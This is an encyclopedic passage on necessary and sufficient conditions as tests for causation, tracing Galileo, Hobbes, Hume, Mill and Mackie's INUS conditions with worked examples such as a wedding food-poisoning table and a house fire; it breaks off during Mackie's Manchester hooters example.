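# Necessary and sufficient conditions as marks of a cause

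## What necessary and sufficient conditions are

A necessary condition for something is one without which it does not happen. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Air is necessary for human life because people die without it, but it is not sufficient, because people who have air can still die of thirst or poison. Decapitation is sufficient for death but not necessary, because people also die in other ways.

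The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" come from logic, and philosophers use them to define concepts. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers, scientists and courts have also used them to tell causes from things that merely accompany an effect. If an effect always occurs when a factor is present (the factor is sufficient) and never occurs when it is absent (the factor is necessary), the factor looks like the cause. A judge who asks whether an injury would have happened but for the driver's carelessness is testing for necessity, as is a biologist who removes a gene to see whether a trait disappears. But smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never develop it and some people who never smoked do, so a cause need be neither necessary nor sufficient in the plainest sense of those words. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have responded by refining what the terms mean, but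 they still disagree about whether any combination of the two conditions captures what it is for one particular event to have caused another.

### Logic, sets and probabilities

Let A and B be conditions that hold in some cases and fail in others. A is sufficient for B if B always holds when A does, and necessary for B if B never holds without A.

Logicians express both necessary and sufficient conditions with the word "if". The ancient Greek logician Philo of Megara held that "if A then B" is false when A holds and B does not, and true in every other case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, the same rule is at the core of the modern "material conditional" of Frege and of Whitehead and Russell. When such a conditional is true, A never holds without B, so A is sufficient for B and B is necessary for A. Suppose the front door is locked and nobody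 means to break it down. Then "If I opened the door, I used the key" is true, so using the key is necessary for opening the door. "I opened the door only if I used the key" means the same thing.

The class of squares lies inside the class of four-sided figures, so being square is sufficient for having four sides, and having four sides is necessary for being square. In general, A is sufficient for B when every case of A is also a case of B, and necessary for B when every case of B is also a case of A. If both hold, the two classes have the same members.

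Probabilities express the relations between classes as proportions. P(B|A) is the probability of B among the cases that have A. A is sufficient for B if P(B|A) = 1, and necessary for B if P(B|not A) = 0. All three versions agree if the number of cases is finite, each case has nonzero probability, and some cases have A while others lack it. Otherwise they can differ slightly. If A never occurs, the logical definition makes it sufficient for everything, since there is no case of A without B, but P(B|A) is undefined. With infinitely many cases, P(B|A) can equal 1 even if some cases of A lack B.

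Any two conditions stand in one of four relations, and Swartz (1997) gives an example of each in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*. A ticket is necessary but not sufficient for winning a lottery. An uneventful scheduled flight is sufficient for getting from Calgary to Vancouver but not necessary, since a car or a horse would also do. Frankie's being older than Johnny is both necessary and sufficient for Johnny's being younger than Frankie. Wanting to succeed is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

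Now take 100 wedding guests. Some ate a certain dish, which counts as the exposure, and some of the 100 fell ill.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Unexposed | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

All 40 guests who ate the dish fell ill, so P(ill|exposed) = 40/40 = 1 and exposure is sufficient for illness. Of the 60 who did not eat it, 20 also fell ill, so P(ill|unexposed) = 20/60, or one third, and exposure is not necessary. Sufficiency requires a probability of exactly 1. If one more guest had eaten the dish and stayed well, P(ill|exposed) would be 40/41, about 0.98, and exposure would not be sufficient.

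Several conditions can be individually necessary and jointly sufficient, as having four sides, equal sides, equal angles and so on are for being a square. Outside geometry, such lists are hard to finish. Swartz quotes a textbook whose author called five conditions jointly sufficient for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player: the machine works, the batteries are good, the earphones are plugged in, the tape has music on it, and the user operates the controls correctly. Swartz's students pointed out that the listener must also not be deaf, must have the earphones on or nearby, and must not die between pressing the button and the start of the music. Swartz sees no practical limit to such additions. This matters for causes because a cause is usually sufficient for its effect only if a great many other conditions are met.

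### Whether the two conditions are converses

Textbooks treat necessity and sufficiency as converse relations, like "taller than" and "shorter than". If Sandra is taller than Louise, then Louise is shorter than Sandra, and vice versa. Likewise, A is sufficient for B exactly when B is necessary for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* calls this account the standard theory. The converse relation follows from the definitions, because "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defined each condition in terms of the other, so that A is sufficient for B when the absence of A is necessary for the absence of B.

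Every wedding guest who ate the dish fell ill, so P(exposed|well) = 0/40 = 0. By the definitions, illness was therefore necessary for exposure. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion sounds absurd because nobody had to fall ill in order to eat the dish.

Part of the trouble lies in the material conditional, which is true whenever both its parts are true, even if they are unrelated. Elephants have four legs and the sun is made of gas, so "if elephants have four legs, then the sun is made of gas" is true, and the sun's being made of gas counts as a necessary condition for elephants' having four legs. By this rule, any truth is necessary for every statement, and any falsehood is sufficient for every statement. Logicians call these results paradoxes of implication. Some non-classical logics avoid many of them by requiring the "if" clause to be relevant to what follows, though it is hard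 to avoid them all.

Comparing classes of cases, as in the wedding table, rules out the sun and elephant examples because the conditions have to vary from case to case, but it doesn't rule out coincidences. All creatures with kidneys have hearts, so having kidneys is sufficient for having a heart, though one can imagine animals for which this fails. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Are Converse Relations*, a defence of the standard theory, accepts this result but calls kidneys "extensionally" sufficient, meaning sufficient among the creatures that actually exist. A set or a table of counts can establish this kind of sufficiency, which is much weaker than a causal link.

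A deeper objection is that the standard theory can reverse the direction of dependence. The linguist James McCawley offered the sentence "If you touch me, I'll scream". By the standard theory it means the same as "You touch me only if I scream", which makes the scream a condition of the touch. The philosopher David Sanford gives a similar pair. Someone says "If he learns to play, I'll buy Lambert a cello", and then adds "Lambert learns to play only if I buy him a cello". If the two sentences were equivalent, the addition would change nothing. But it leaves Lambert with no prospect of a cello, because he must learn to play before getting the cello he needs in order to learn.

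Wertheimer (1968), in *Conditions*, had already rejected the converse claim. He held that a condition must be in some way prior to its consequence and must not depend on it. Where voters must be 21, being 21 is a necessary condition of being a voter, but being a voter is a consequence of being 21, not a condition of it. Wertheimer argued that people accept the converse claim because they confuse evidence with dependence. If P is a condition of Q, facts about either are evidence about the other, but only Q depends on P. Ingthorsson, in *The Logical vs. the Ontological Understanding of Conditions*, also rejects the claim, using an example from physics. Lightning is necessary and sufficient for thunder, so by the standard theory thunder is necessary and sufficient for lightning, yet thunder does nothing to bring lightning about.

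Later writers describe Wertheimer's contrast as one between a reason why something is so and a reason for thinking it is so. Someone's using the key is a reason why the door opened, while the door's having opened without violence is a reason for thinking that someone used the key. The same sentence can express either kind of reason. "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar" may mean that Solange's contributions make seminars good, or that she has a knack for picking the good ones. Either way, the listener can infer from her presence that the seminar was good, but her presence explains why it was good only on the first reading.

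Defenders of the textbook claim can accept all this. Gomes (2009) argues in *Are Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Converse Relations?* that the counterexamples arise from reading "necessary condition" as "necessary cause" where it should be "necessary effect". If touching Jean is a sufficient cause of her screaming, her scream is a necessary effect of the touch, so if she does not scream, nobody touched her. Likewise, a necessary cause has a sufficient effect. If a person's pulse goes above 100 only when she does heavy exercise, the exercise is a necessary cause of the fast pulse. The fast pulse is a sufficient effect of the exercise, since one can infer the exercise from the pulse alone. Gomes attributes much of the remaining strangeness to tense, since "Butter has been heated only if it melts" sounds better than "Butter is heated only if it melts". He also cautions that in nearly every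 causal use of the two terms, sufficiency and necessity hold only within a range of circumstances that the speaker leaves unstated. The pulse example, for instance, assumes that the person has not been injected with adrenaline, which would also raise her pulse.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Are Converse Relations* defends the same conclusion but rejects this argument for it. Critics had objected that an effect is not in any sense a condition of its cause, and calling the scream a necessary effect does not answer them. Moreover, a "sufficient effect" is sufficient only for an inference, so the causal vocabulary adds nothing. The paper proposes instead that a condition is a property a thing may have, and that sufficiency is a relation of inference between having one property and having another. Lightning and thunder then no longer count as an example, because they are events and not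 properties. This reply seems inadequate, since the same problem arises if we describe them as two properties of a storm, producing lightning and producing thunder.

The two camps hardly differ on the facts. Both agree that one may infer lightning from thunder and that thunder does not produce lightning, but they disagree about which of these relations to call a "condition". As defined in logic, sets and simple probabilities, the two conditions are converses, so they don't show the direction of causation. Someone who knows only that A is necessary and sufficient for B cannot tell whether A caused B, B caused A, or neither caused the other. In Gomes's example, Lilly and Bob are late for work on the same days because they take the same train. An argument by the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart shows the kind of mistake that can result from neglecting this point. In 1915 he observed that drunkenness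 implies drinking while drinking does not imply drunkenness, and he concluded that drunkenness causes the drinking. Anyone who wants to define causes through the two conditions has to get the direction from something else, such as the order of events in time or the result of changing A and watching B.

### Definitions and causal claims

Much of twentieth-century philosophy used necessary and sufficient conditions to analyse concepts, a purpose unrelated to how one thing produces another. To analyse knowledge, for example, philosophers looked for conditions that were individually necessary and jointly sufficient for applying the word. Shaffer, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, describes this search as the orthodox account of what analytic philosophy does. In the stock example, being unmarried and being a man are each necessary for being a bachelor, and together they are sufficient.

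A man's being unmarried does not cause him to be a bachelor in the way a spark causes a fire, because the two descriptions refer to a single state of affairs. Wertheimer concluded that being an unmarried male is not even a condition of being a bachelor, since nothing can be a condition of itself. Writers on causation rule out such cases by requiring that cause and effect be distinct, which means that they are not identical, that neither is part of the other and that neither implies the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write the name, because it was part of writing it.

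Asking for the necessary and sufficient conditions of being a cause, which is asking for a definition of "cause", is easy to confuse with asking whether a cause is necessary or sufficient for its effect. In 1965, J. L. Mackie answered the first question in terms of conditions for the effect. He proposed that a cause is at least an indispensable part of some combination of conditions that is sufficient for the effect.

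### General and actual causes

"Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a claim about kinds of event, while "The drought caused the famine" is about one drought and one famine. Philosophers call the first type or general causation, and the second token, singular or actual causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, suggests that scientists care most about general causation, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", and contrasts it with the claim that David's 30 years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, observes that the statement that Suzy's throwing a stone broke a window concerns that throw and that window, and doesn't commit the speaker to any view about throws or stones in general.

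The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) sets out three positions on how general and particular causal claims relate. David Lewis and others hold that general claims merely generalise over particular ones. Such a generalisation need not cover most cases. For example, mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, though most mosquitoes do not. Hume, Mill and Mackie started from regularities among kinds of event, and took a particular event to be a cause because it falls under one. This view has trouble with some examples, such as a golfer's ball that hits a tree and bounces into the hole. The shot into the tree caused the hole-in-one, but hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one. Ellery Eells took neither kind of claim as basic. He noted that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one, so there are no particular deaths for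 the general claim to summarise.

The definitions by sets and by simple probabilities fit general causal claims much better than claims about particular events, because they compare many cases with A and many without, and a particular event happens only once. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of causation, reports that every existing framework has a precise definition of general causality, but that a universal mathematical definition of actual causality, which concerns particular events, has been elusive. It adds that some authors would settle for several definitions. At the wedding, all 40 guests who ate the dish fell ill, so eating it was sufficient for illness among the guests. But a third of those who didn't eat it also fell ill, and the table doesn't show whether any particular one of the 40 would have fallen ill without it. Even if he would have, the dish may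 still have been what made him ill.

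## Why constant presence and absence came to be taken as marks of a cause

In 1623 Galileo Galilei published a polemic against the Jesuit astronomer Orazio Grassi that contains an early statement of the two conditions as a test for causes. Grassi had argued that a comet lay beyond the Moon because a telescope enlarged the Moon a great deal and the comet hardly at all. He claimed that telescopes magnify near objects more than distant ones, reasoning that looking at something near requires a longer tube and a longer tube magnifies more, so nearness causes the greater magnification. Galileo replied that a cause, properly speaking, is only something whose presence the effect always follows and whose removal removes the effect. The length of the tube passes this test, since the slightest lengthening enlarges the image at any distance. Nearness fails it, because if the tube stays the same length,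 an object can come in from 100,000 paces to 50 without being magnified more. Nobody has to adjust the tube for objects more than about half a mile away, so a telescope magnifies the Moon and the stars by the same factor, and Grassi's argument fails.

Galileo also parodied the chain of causes. Misers live soberly and sober living preserves health, so by Grassi's reasoning avarice keeps people healthy. But misers also save money by dining often with friends and relatives, and many feasts make people ill, so by the same reasoning avarice causes disease. Galileo's conclusion, however, depends on keeping the tube at a fixed length. Observers who refocus for each object find that magnification does increase as the object comes closer.

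The first half of Galileo's test is sufficiency and the second is necessity. He wrote of removing the cause, as an experimenter does, and not merely of its absence. Ducheyne (2006), in *Galileo's Interventionist Notion of "Cause"*, argues that this "interventionist" notion of cause was new and closely tied to Galileo's experimental method. The wax experiment in Galileo's *A Discourse Presented to the Most Serene Don Cosimo II*, a 1612 work on floating bodies, supports that reading. Galileo's opponents, who followed Aristotle, held that a broad, flat shape keeps a heavy body afloat, citing the fact that a ball of ebony sinks while a thin ebony board rests on the surface. Galileo took a ball of wax about the size of an orange and mixed in lead filings until it just barely sank, so that removing one grain of lead brought it back up. He then flattened the same wax into a thin cake and tried again.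 The single grain still determined whether the wax sank or rose, and the shape affected only its speed. For that piece of wax, the extra grain was both necessary and sufficient for sinking, and the shape was neither.

Galileo observed that a dry ebony board floats in a small hollow below the level of the water, and he argued that it carries down a layer of air that makes the whole lighter than water. Spreading a single small drop over the top makes the board sink. Yet ten or twenty drops placed on a board that is already floating do not sink it, so the added weight is not the reason. Galileo's test showed that the dry surface mattered, but not why. Physicists now explain the floating by surface tension, which keeps the water from closing over a dry surface.

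### Hobbes's entire cause

Galileo applied the two conditions to a single factor, but Thomas Hobbes, in *De Corpore* (1655), applied them to everything that contributes to an effect. In a passage Machamer quotes in *The Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, he defined an "entire cause" as all the relevant properties of the body that acts and the body it acts on. When all of them are present, we cannot conceive of the effect failing to occur at that same instant, and "if any one of them be wanting" we cannot conceive of it occurring. For a flame to set paper alight, for example, the flame must be hot and the paper must be dry. Each property is necessary but not sufficient, and all such properties together would be sufficient. Hobbes called each of these properties a *causa sine qua non*, a cause without which the effect does not happen.

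Hobbes concluded from this that everything that happens is necessary, because every effect has an entire cause and an entire cause guarantees its effect. On his view, tomorrow's rain already has its causes, and people call it chance only because they do not yet see them.

The second half of the definition, though, fails when either of two sets of properties can produce an effect, because removing a property from the first set will not prevent the effect if the second set is complete. For example, a match will not light damp paper, but a furnace will burn it. Hobbes's definition therefore works as it stands only for effects that have a single entire cause, or for effects described so narrowly that only one set of properties could produce them.

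### Hume's two clauses

David Hume observed that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see the second ball move but don't perceive any power in the first that makes the second move. After seeing many similar collisions, people expect the motion as soon as they see the impact, and they begin to call one event the cause and the other the effect. Hume concluded that the idea of a necessary connection comes from this habit of expectation.

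In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he accordingly defined a cause without mentioning powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), his definition requires that a cause come before its effect, that it be next to the effect in space and time, and that events of its kind are always followed by events of the effect's kind. The order in time distinguishes cause from effect, which necessity and sufficiency cannot do by themselves, though it also rules out causes that are simultaneous with their effects, as Hobbes's were. The third requirement, which Hume called constant conjunction, rules out coincidences. Fenton-Glynn's *Causation* illustrates this with a scene from the film *Saving Private Ryan*, in which an officer fires his pistol at a tank just as a bomb from an aircraft destroys it. The bullet struck just before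 the explosion and in the same place, but his five earlier shots had no such result, so the bullet does not count as the cause.

On this theory, a cause is sufficient for its effect only in the weak, "extensional" sense in which having kidneys is sufficient for having a heart. Hume denied that any stronger guarantee exists in the objects themselves.

In the section *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection* of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume again defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then presented this as a restatement: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

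The first clause tests for sufficiency and the second for necessity. At the wedding, eating the dish meets the first clause, but it may fail the second for some of the guests who ate it, since other guests fell ill without eating it. We can check the first clause, at least for past cases, by watching what happens. The second concerns what would have happened in a situation that did not arise, which nobody can observe.

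Hume may have thought the two clauses equivalent because of a rule from his *Treatise*, that the same effect never arises except from the same cause. If illness could come only from the dish, then everyone who fell ill must have eaten it, and without it no one would have fallen ill. Under this rule, an effect that always follows its cause also never occurs without it. But the rule is false of most effects as people ordinarily describe them. Without it, a definition of cause must use one of the clauses or require both. Later philosophers built separate theories on each clause.

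### Mill's whole set of conditions

In 1843, John Stuart Mill objected that constant conjunction seldom holds between a single earlier event and a later one. In his example, a person eats a certain dish and dies of it, but other people eat the same dish and live. Death invariably follows only from a combination, such as eating the dish and having "a particular bodily constitution". Fenton-Glynn suggests a severe peanut allergy as a modern example. Mill held that the "real Cause" is all of these antecedents together, although people usually pick out one and call the rest conditions.

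Mill's whole set resembles Hobbes's entire cause, but Mill included negative conditions, meaning the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect. For example, the person with the allergy dies only if nobody injects adrenaline in time. Mill also required the regularity to be a law of nature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, the cause of an event of kind E consists of the presence of factors C₁ to Cₙ and the absence of factors D₁ to Dₘ. The C factors must occur before the effect and next to it, and it must be a law that E follows whenever all the C factors and none of the D factors are present.

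This removes Hume's difficulty with the dish, but it makes each cause a very large set of conditions. Two people who die after eating the same dish may have died of different causes in Mill's sense, if one had an allergy and the other a weak heart. Each whole set is sufficient for death but not necessary for it.

### Three reasons for the marks

Hume gave one reason for caring about causes when he wrote that the sciences are useful because they teach people "to control and regulate future events by their causes". We can bring about an effect if we can produce something sufficient for it, and we can prevent the effect if we can remove something necessary for it. Someone who knew that a germ was necessary for a disease could end the disease by eliminating the germ, whatever else contributed to the disease.

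This is a good reason to look for necessary and sufficient conditions, but only if the conditions hold when somebody interferes. Thunder is necessary and sufficient for lightning, but muffling the thunder would not stop the lightning. People also do not need strict necessity or sufficiency to control events. Giving up smoking prevents many lung cancers, even though some people who never smoked develop the disease. Striking a match is a good way to light a fire, even though matches sometimes fail. Control requires that changing one thing changes the other, or at least its chances. A necessary and sufficient condition that we can manipulate is the ideal case.

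Galileo's phrase "that, and no other" suggests another reason, that a factor both necessary and sufficient for an effect excludes its rivals. Suppose that E occurs in exactly the cases where A does, and let B be any other candidate that sometimes differs from A. If B is present in some case where A is absent, then E is absent too, so B is not sufficient. If B is absent in some case where A is present, then E occurs without B, so B is not necessary. Galileo rejected nearness as the cause of magnification in this way, by finding cases in which the distance changed but the length of the tube did not.

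The proof does not exclude a B that always accompanies A. If a switch always closes a circuit and the closed circuit always lights a lamp, and the lamp lights in no other way, then pressing the switch and closing the circuit are both necessary and sufficient for the lighting. So is anything else that always accompanies the lighting, including its effects. When the proof does exclude B, it shows only that B is not necessary and sufficient, and B may still be a cause. In Mill's example, eating the dish is neither necessary nor sufficient for death, since people die in other ways and most people who eat it survive, yet it helped to kill the diner.

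Requiring both conditions is also attractive because it seems to yield a single, complete explanation. If the cause is sufficient, nothing needs to be added, because the effect could not have failed to occur given the cause, and if every part of the cause is necessary, nothing can be removed. Hobbes's entire cause meets both conditions by definition.

In practice nobody can state such an explanation in full. The list of conditions for hearing music from a Walkman kept growing as students thought of more ways to fail, and Mill's negative conditions make it longer, since one would have to name everything that could have interfered. Some effects may have no sufficient cause. If an atom has only a certain chance of decaying in the next hour, no list of present conditions guarantees that it will. And when different sets of conditions can produce the same effect, none of those sets is necessary.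 Describing the diner's death more narrowly, as a death from a peanut allergy, makes the allergy necessary only because the description already includes it, which doesn't explain how the death came about.

### Finding a cause by elimination

The argument about rivals also suggests that causes can be found by listing the candidates and striking out those that fail. Mill had described several methods for finding causes by comparing cases. In the method of agreement, an investigator compares cases in which the effect occurs and looks for what they share. In the method of difference, the investigator compares a case in which the effect occurs with one in which it does not, and looks for how they differ. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright recast these methods as ways of eliminating candidates for necessary and sufficient conditions.

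By definition, a single case of the effect without a factor shows that the factor is not necessary, and a single case of the factor without the effect shows that it is not sufficient. So one uses agreement to rule out candidates for necessary conditions, and difference to rule out candidates for sufficient conditions.

Suppose that three people dine together and two fall ill.

| | Oysters | Salad | Wine | Result |
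|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner 1 | yes | yes | yes | ill |
| Diner 2 | yes | no | yes | ill |
| Diner 3 | no | yes | yes | well |

The first step is agreement. Diners 1 and 2 both fell ill, and diner 2 had no salad, so salad is not necessary for the illness. Oysters and wine remain, because both diners had them. The second step compares diners 1 and 3, whose dinners differ only in the oysters. Diner 3 had salad and wine and stayed well, so neither is sufficient. If exactly one item on the menu is necessary and sufficient for the illness, it is therefore the oysters.

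That "if" matters, partly because the cause might be a combination of items. The three items give seven possibilities, counting each item alone. Diner 3 stayed well, which rules out salad alone, wine alone and the two together as sufficient conditions. The remaining four all include oysters. Diner 2 fell ill without salad, so no combination that includes salad is necessary, which removes two more. That leaves oysters alone, and oysters with wine. The three dinners cannot distinguish between these because nobody ate oysters without drinking wine. A fourth diner who had oysters and water would settle the question. If that diner fell ill, wine would not be necessary, leaving oysters alone. If that diner stayed well, oysters alone would not be sufficient, leaving oysters with wine.

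The result also depends on a complete list. Suppose the restaurant served the oysters with a contaminated sauce. Diners 1 and 2 had the sauce and diner 3 did not, so it would have remained after both steps if anyone had listed it. Without it on the list, we would wrongly conclude that the oysters were the cause, and no number of further diners who ate oysters with sauce would correct the mistake. We can rule out a listed factor by elimination, but we can identify the cause this way only if we already know that it is on the list. Mill believed that every event has some invariable antecedent, which would guarantee that there is a cause to find but not that anyone has thought of it.

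This reasoning also assumes that the illness has the same cause in everyone who falls ill. Suppose instead that diner 1 is allergic to something in the salad and would have been fine with only oysters and wine, while diner 2 has a similar problem with oysters. Then the salad made diner 1 ill, although diner 2 fell ill without it and diner 3 ate it safely. Both steps correctly eliminate the salad, since it is neither necessary nor sufficient for illness among the diners, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the salad did not make diner 1 ill. Mill acknowledged in *A System of Logic* that, for simplicity, he had presented the methods as if each effect were connected with only one cause. His own example of the fatal dish shows how easily that assumption fails.

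An experimenter can reduce these difficulties by comparing a thing with itself. Galileo did not have to list the properties of his wax, because the same wax sank with the grain of lead and rose without it. A property he overlooked could not explain the difference if it stayed the same. He still had to make sure that nothing else changed when he removed the grain. Biologists who remove a gene and then restore it must also check that nothing else has changed.

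### Regularities that are not causes

Cocks regularly crow before sunrise, but their crowing does not cause it. If constant conjunction were enough for causation, the crowing would count as a cause. Mill replied that this regularity is an accident and not a law of nature. Fenton-Glynn illustrates the same problem with an imaginary isotope of which only one atom ever exists. The atom decays next to Abraham Lincoln just before he delivers the Gettysburg Address, so every decay of that isotope is followed by a famous speech. Nobody would conclude that the decay caused the speech. If we require that the laws of nature entail the regularity, the decay no longer counts as a cause.

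The reply needs an account of laws that does not rely on causes, or the definition becomes circular. Mill took the laws to be the most general regularities, from which the others follow. Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed this into the best system account. The truths about the world can be organised into deductive systems with axioms in many ways. A system is simple if it has few axioms and strong if many truths follow from it. These aims conflict, because a system with an axiom for every truth would be very strong but not simple, while a system with one uncomplicated axiom might say almost nothing. A law is a generalisation that belongs to every system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that the best balance seems to depend partly on how people prefer to organise their knowledge. If it does, what causes what also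 depends partly on those preferences.

The appeal to laws deals well with the isotope but less well with the cocks. Cocks crow before dawn because their internal clock follows the daily cycle of light, which is caused by the Earth's rotation, as is the sunrise. The link between crowing and sunrise is therefore not accidental, and laws together with facts about the Earth and birds may well entail it. The same difficulty affects other joint effects of a common cause. Requiring necessity rules out the crowing more simply. The sun rose for billions of years before there were any cocks and would rise tomorrow if every cock fell silent, so the crowing fails the second half of Galileo's test, whether or not it passes the first.

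### Causes that happen only once

The opposite objection is that something can be a cause without any regularity. On the usual account, a giant meteor caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. Under Hume's definition, this is true only if an event like the extinction follows every event like the impact. But the next giant meteor will not make the dinosaurs extinct, because they already are. More generally, it seems odd that whether this meteor killed the dinosaurs should depend on what other meteors do elsewhere and at other times.

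A defender of the regularity theory can choose the kinds differently, treating the impact as an instance of "a very large meteor strikes a planet with life on it" and the extinction as an instance of "many species die out". But if the descriptions are broad, the regularity is probably false, since some large impacts kill off few species. If they are so narrow that only this impact fits them, the regularity is true but trivial, like the regularity about the single atom and the famous speech.

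A regularity theory can account for a single case of causation, such as a meteor impact causing the extinction of the dinosaurs, without a law about meteors and dinosaurs. It is enough if more general laws about heat, dust, sunlight and what animals need to live, together with the conditions at the time, entail that the extinction would follow. Mill's theory allows for this because it concerns the whole set of conditions, and a set that occurs only once can still fall under laws that apply to many other events. This seems to be the best account of such cases available to a regularity theorist, and it explains how geologists can support a claim about a single impact with evidence from physics and biology.

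Part of the objection remains, because if laws are only patterns in what happens, then whether the meteor killed the dinosaurs depends partly on events far away. Philosophers who find this unacceptable can turn to Hume's second clause and ask whether the dinosaurs would have survived if the meteor had missed. That question is about one impact and one extinction, but answering it still requires the same general laws.

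## Causes as parts of sufficient combinations

Most things people call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. Mill argued that the real cause is the whole set of conditions that guarantees the effect, but people who investigate fires or diseases usually want to know about one factor at a time. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) asked what role a single factor plays in such a set.

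Suppose a house catches fire and experts blame a short circuit at a certain place in the wiring. They do not mean that the short circuit was necessary, because they know that an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. They also do not mean that it was sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot.

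Mackie explains that the short circuit belonged to a cluster of conditions that together guaranteed a fire. Some were positive, such as the presence of flammable material, and some negative, such as the absence of a sprinkler. The cluster was minimal, meaning that if we take away any one condition, the rest no longer guarantee a fire. It was not necessary, because other clusters, such as one that includes the oil stove, could also have started a fire. But if we list every minimal cluster and join them with "or", the list as a whole is both necessary and sufficient for a fire, since a fire breaks out whenever one of the clusters is complete and never otherwise.

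Let E be the fire, C₁ the short circuit, and C₂ the presence of flammable material with no sprinkler above it. Let D₁ be the overturning of a lit stove, and suppose for simplicity that this always starts a fire and that there are no other clusters. Then

(C₁ and C₂) or D₁ if and only if E.

The short circuit is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a cluster that is unnecessary but sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition, after the initials. He preferred "non-redundant" to "necessary" because something else, such as a spark from a welder's torch, might replace the short circuit in the cluster. C₂ is also an INUS condition, and Mackie thought it arbitrary to call one part of a cluster the main cause and another secondary.

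Some causes are more than INUS conditions, because one or both parts of the formula may be missing.

| The full condition for E | What C₁ is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (C₁ and C₂) or D₁ | an INUS condition | a short circuit, for a fire |
| C₁ or D₁ | sufficient but not necessary | decapitation, for death |
| C₁ and C₂ | necessary but not sufficient | the yellow fever virus, for yellow fever |
| C₁ | necessary and sufficient | a closed circuit, for the light of an ideal lamp |

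Mackie covered all four cases with the phrase "at least an INUS condition". He suggested that people call the virus "the" cause of yellow fever because every cluster contains it, whereas eating sweets is only "a" cause of tooth decay.

On Mackie's account, someone who says that the short circuit caused the fire usually claims that the short circuit is at least an INUS condition of the fire, that it occurred, that the rest of its cluster was present, and that no cluster without it was complete. The speaker need not know what the rest of the cluster was, or what the other clusters are, just as we can know that someone is at the door without knowing who it is. Mackie read general claims in much the same way. An economist who says that restricting credit causes unemployment means that restricting credit is part of some cluster sufficient for unemployment, and can admit that unemployment also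 arises in other ways.

Mackie's account assumes that the effect has some necessary and sufficient condition. If some fires broke out without any sufficient condition, no list of sufficient clusters would cover every fire, and by Mackie's definition the short circuit would not be an INUS condition.

### The causal field

Taken literally, even the whole cluster does not guarantee the fire, since a nuclear explosion might destroy the Earth just after the short circuit. The list of conditions for hearing music from a Walkman grew without limit for the same reason. To deal with this, Mackie borrowed the idea of a causal field from the philosopher John Anderson. The field is the background we take for granted when we ask a causal question, and a cause must distinguish the cases within the field where the effect occurs from those where it does not. The experts are asking why this house caught fire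 on this occasion and not on others. The cluster need only be sufficient within that field, which excludes cases where the Earth is destroyed.

The choice of field can change which factor counts as the cause. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier?", in which case the answer may be his exposure to radiation. But it may also mean "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?" Exposure cannot be the answer then, because everyone in the field was exposed, but something in the man's constitution might be.

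A feature can be part of the field or a possible cause, but not both. If we say that the house burned partly because of the flammable material, we imply that it would still have been the same house without that material. Mackie accepted that the choice between the two is largely arbitrary. His account therefore makes causes relative to a question, but once the field is settled, whether a factor is an INUS condition is a matter of fact.

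### Evidence from one comparison

The example of the diners who ate oysters, salad and wine showed how much an investigator must assume to find a cause that is both necessary and sufficient. Mackie showed that a much weaker assumption is enough to find an INUS condition. To see how, suppose that we dip a piece of blue litmus paper in a liquid, it turns red, and nothing else relevant changes. We also assume that some condition made up of relevant factors is necessary and sufficient for its turning red, though we do not know what that condition is.

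1. Before the dipping the paper was not red, so no sufficient cluster was complete.
2. After the dipping it was red, so at least one cluster was complete.
3. A cluster that does not include the dipping consists of factors that stayed the same. It was incomplete before, so it was still incomplete afterwards.
4. The complete cluster therefore includes the dipping.

So the dipping is at least an INUS condition. If several things changed at once, the cause is among them by the same argument. For example, drinking wine causes intoxication, and later experiments can trace the effect to the alcohol.

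Later evidence can still overturn the conclusion. In the restaurant case, suppose that people who eat the contaminated sauce without oysters fall ill, and that people who eat oysters without the sauce stay well. This removes the reason for believing that the oysters are an INUS condition, though they might still be one as part of some other cluster.

### Effects that pass the test

In the formula for the house fire, suppose there was a fire (E) and nobody overturned a stove (not D₁). Then the other cluster must have been complete, so there was a short circuit (C₁). "E and not D₁" is therefore sufficient for C₁. It is also minimal, because the absence of an overturned stove does not imply a short circuit on its own, and neither does a fire, since a stove might have caused it. So the fire is a non-redundant part of a sufficient cluster for the short circuit.

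Mackie stated the general result that if A is at least an INUS condition of P, and A has some necessary and sufficient condition, then P is at least an INUS condition of A. Fire investigators make this kind of inference when they rule out the other possible causes of a fire and conclude that there was a short circuit. The inference is sound even though the fire did not cause the short circuit.

The better-known counterexample, which Mackie discussed in his 1974 book *The Cement of the Universe*, concerns two effects of a common cause. At five o'clock the factory hooters sound in Manchester, and at the same hour workers in London stop work and go home. The Londoners cannot hear the Manchester hooters. The letters now have new meanings:

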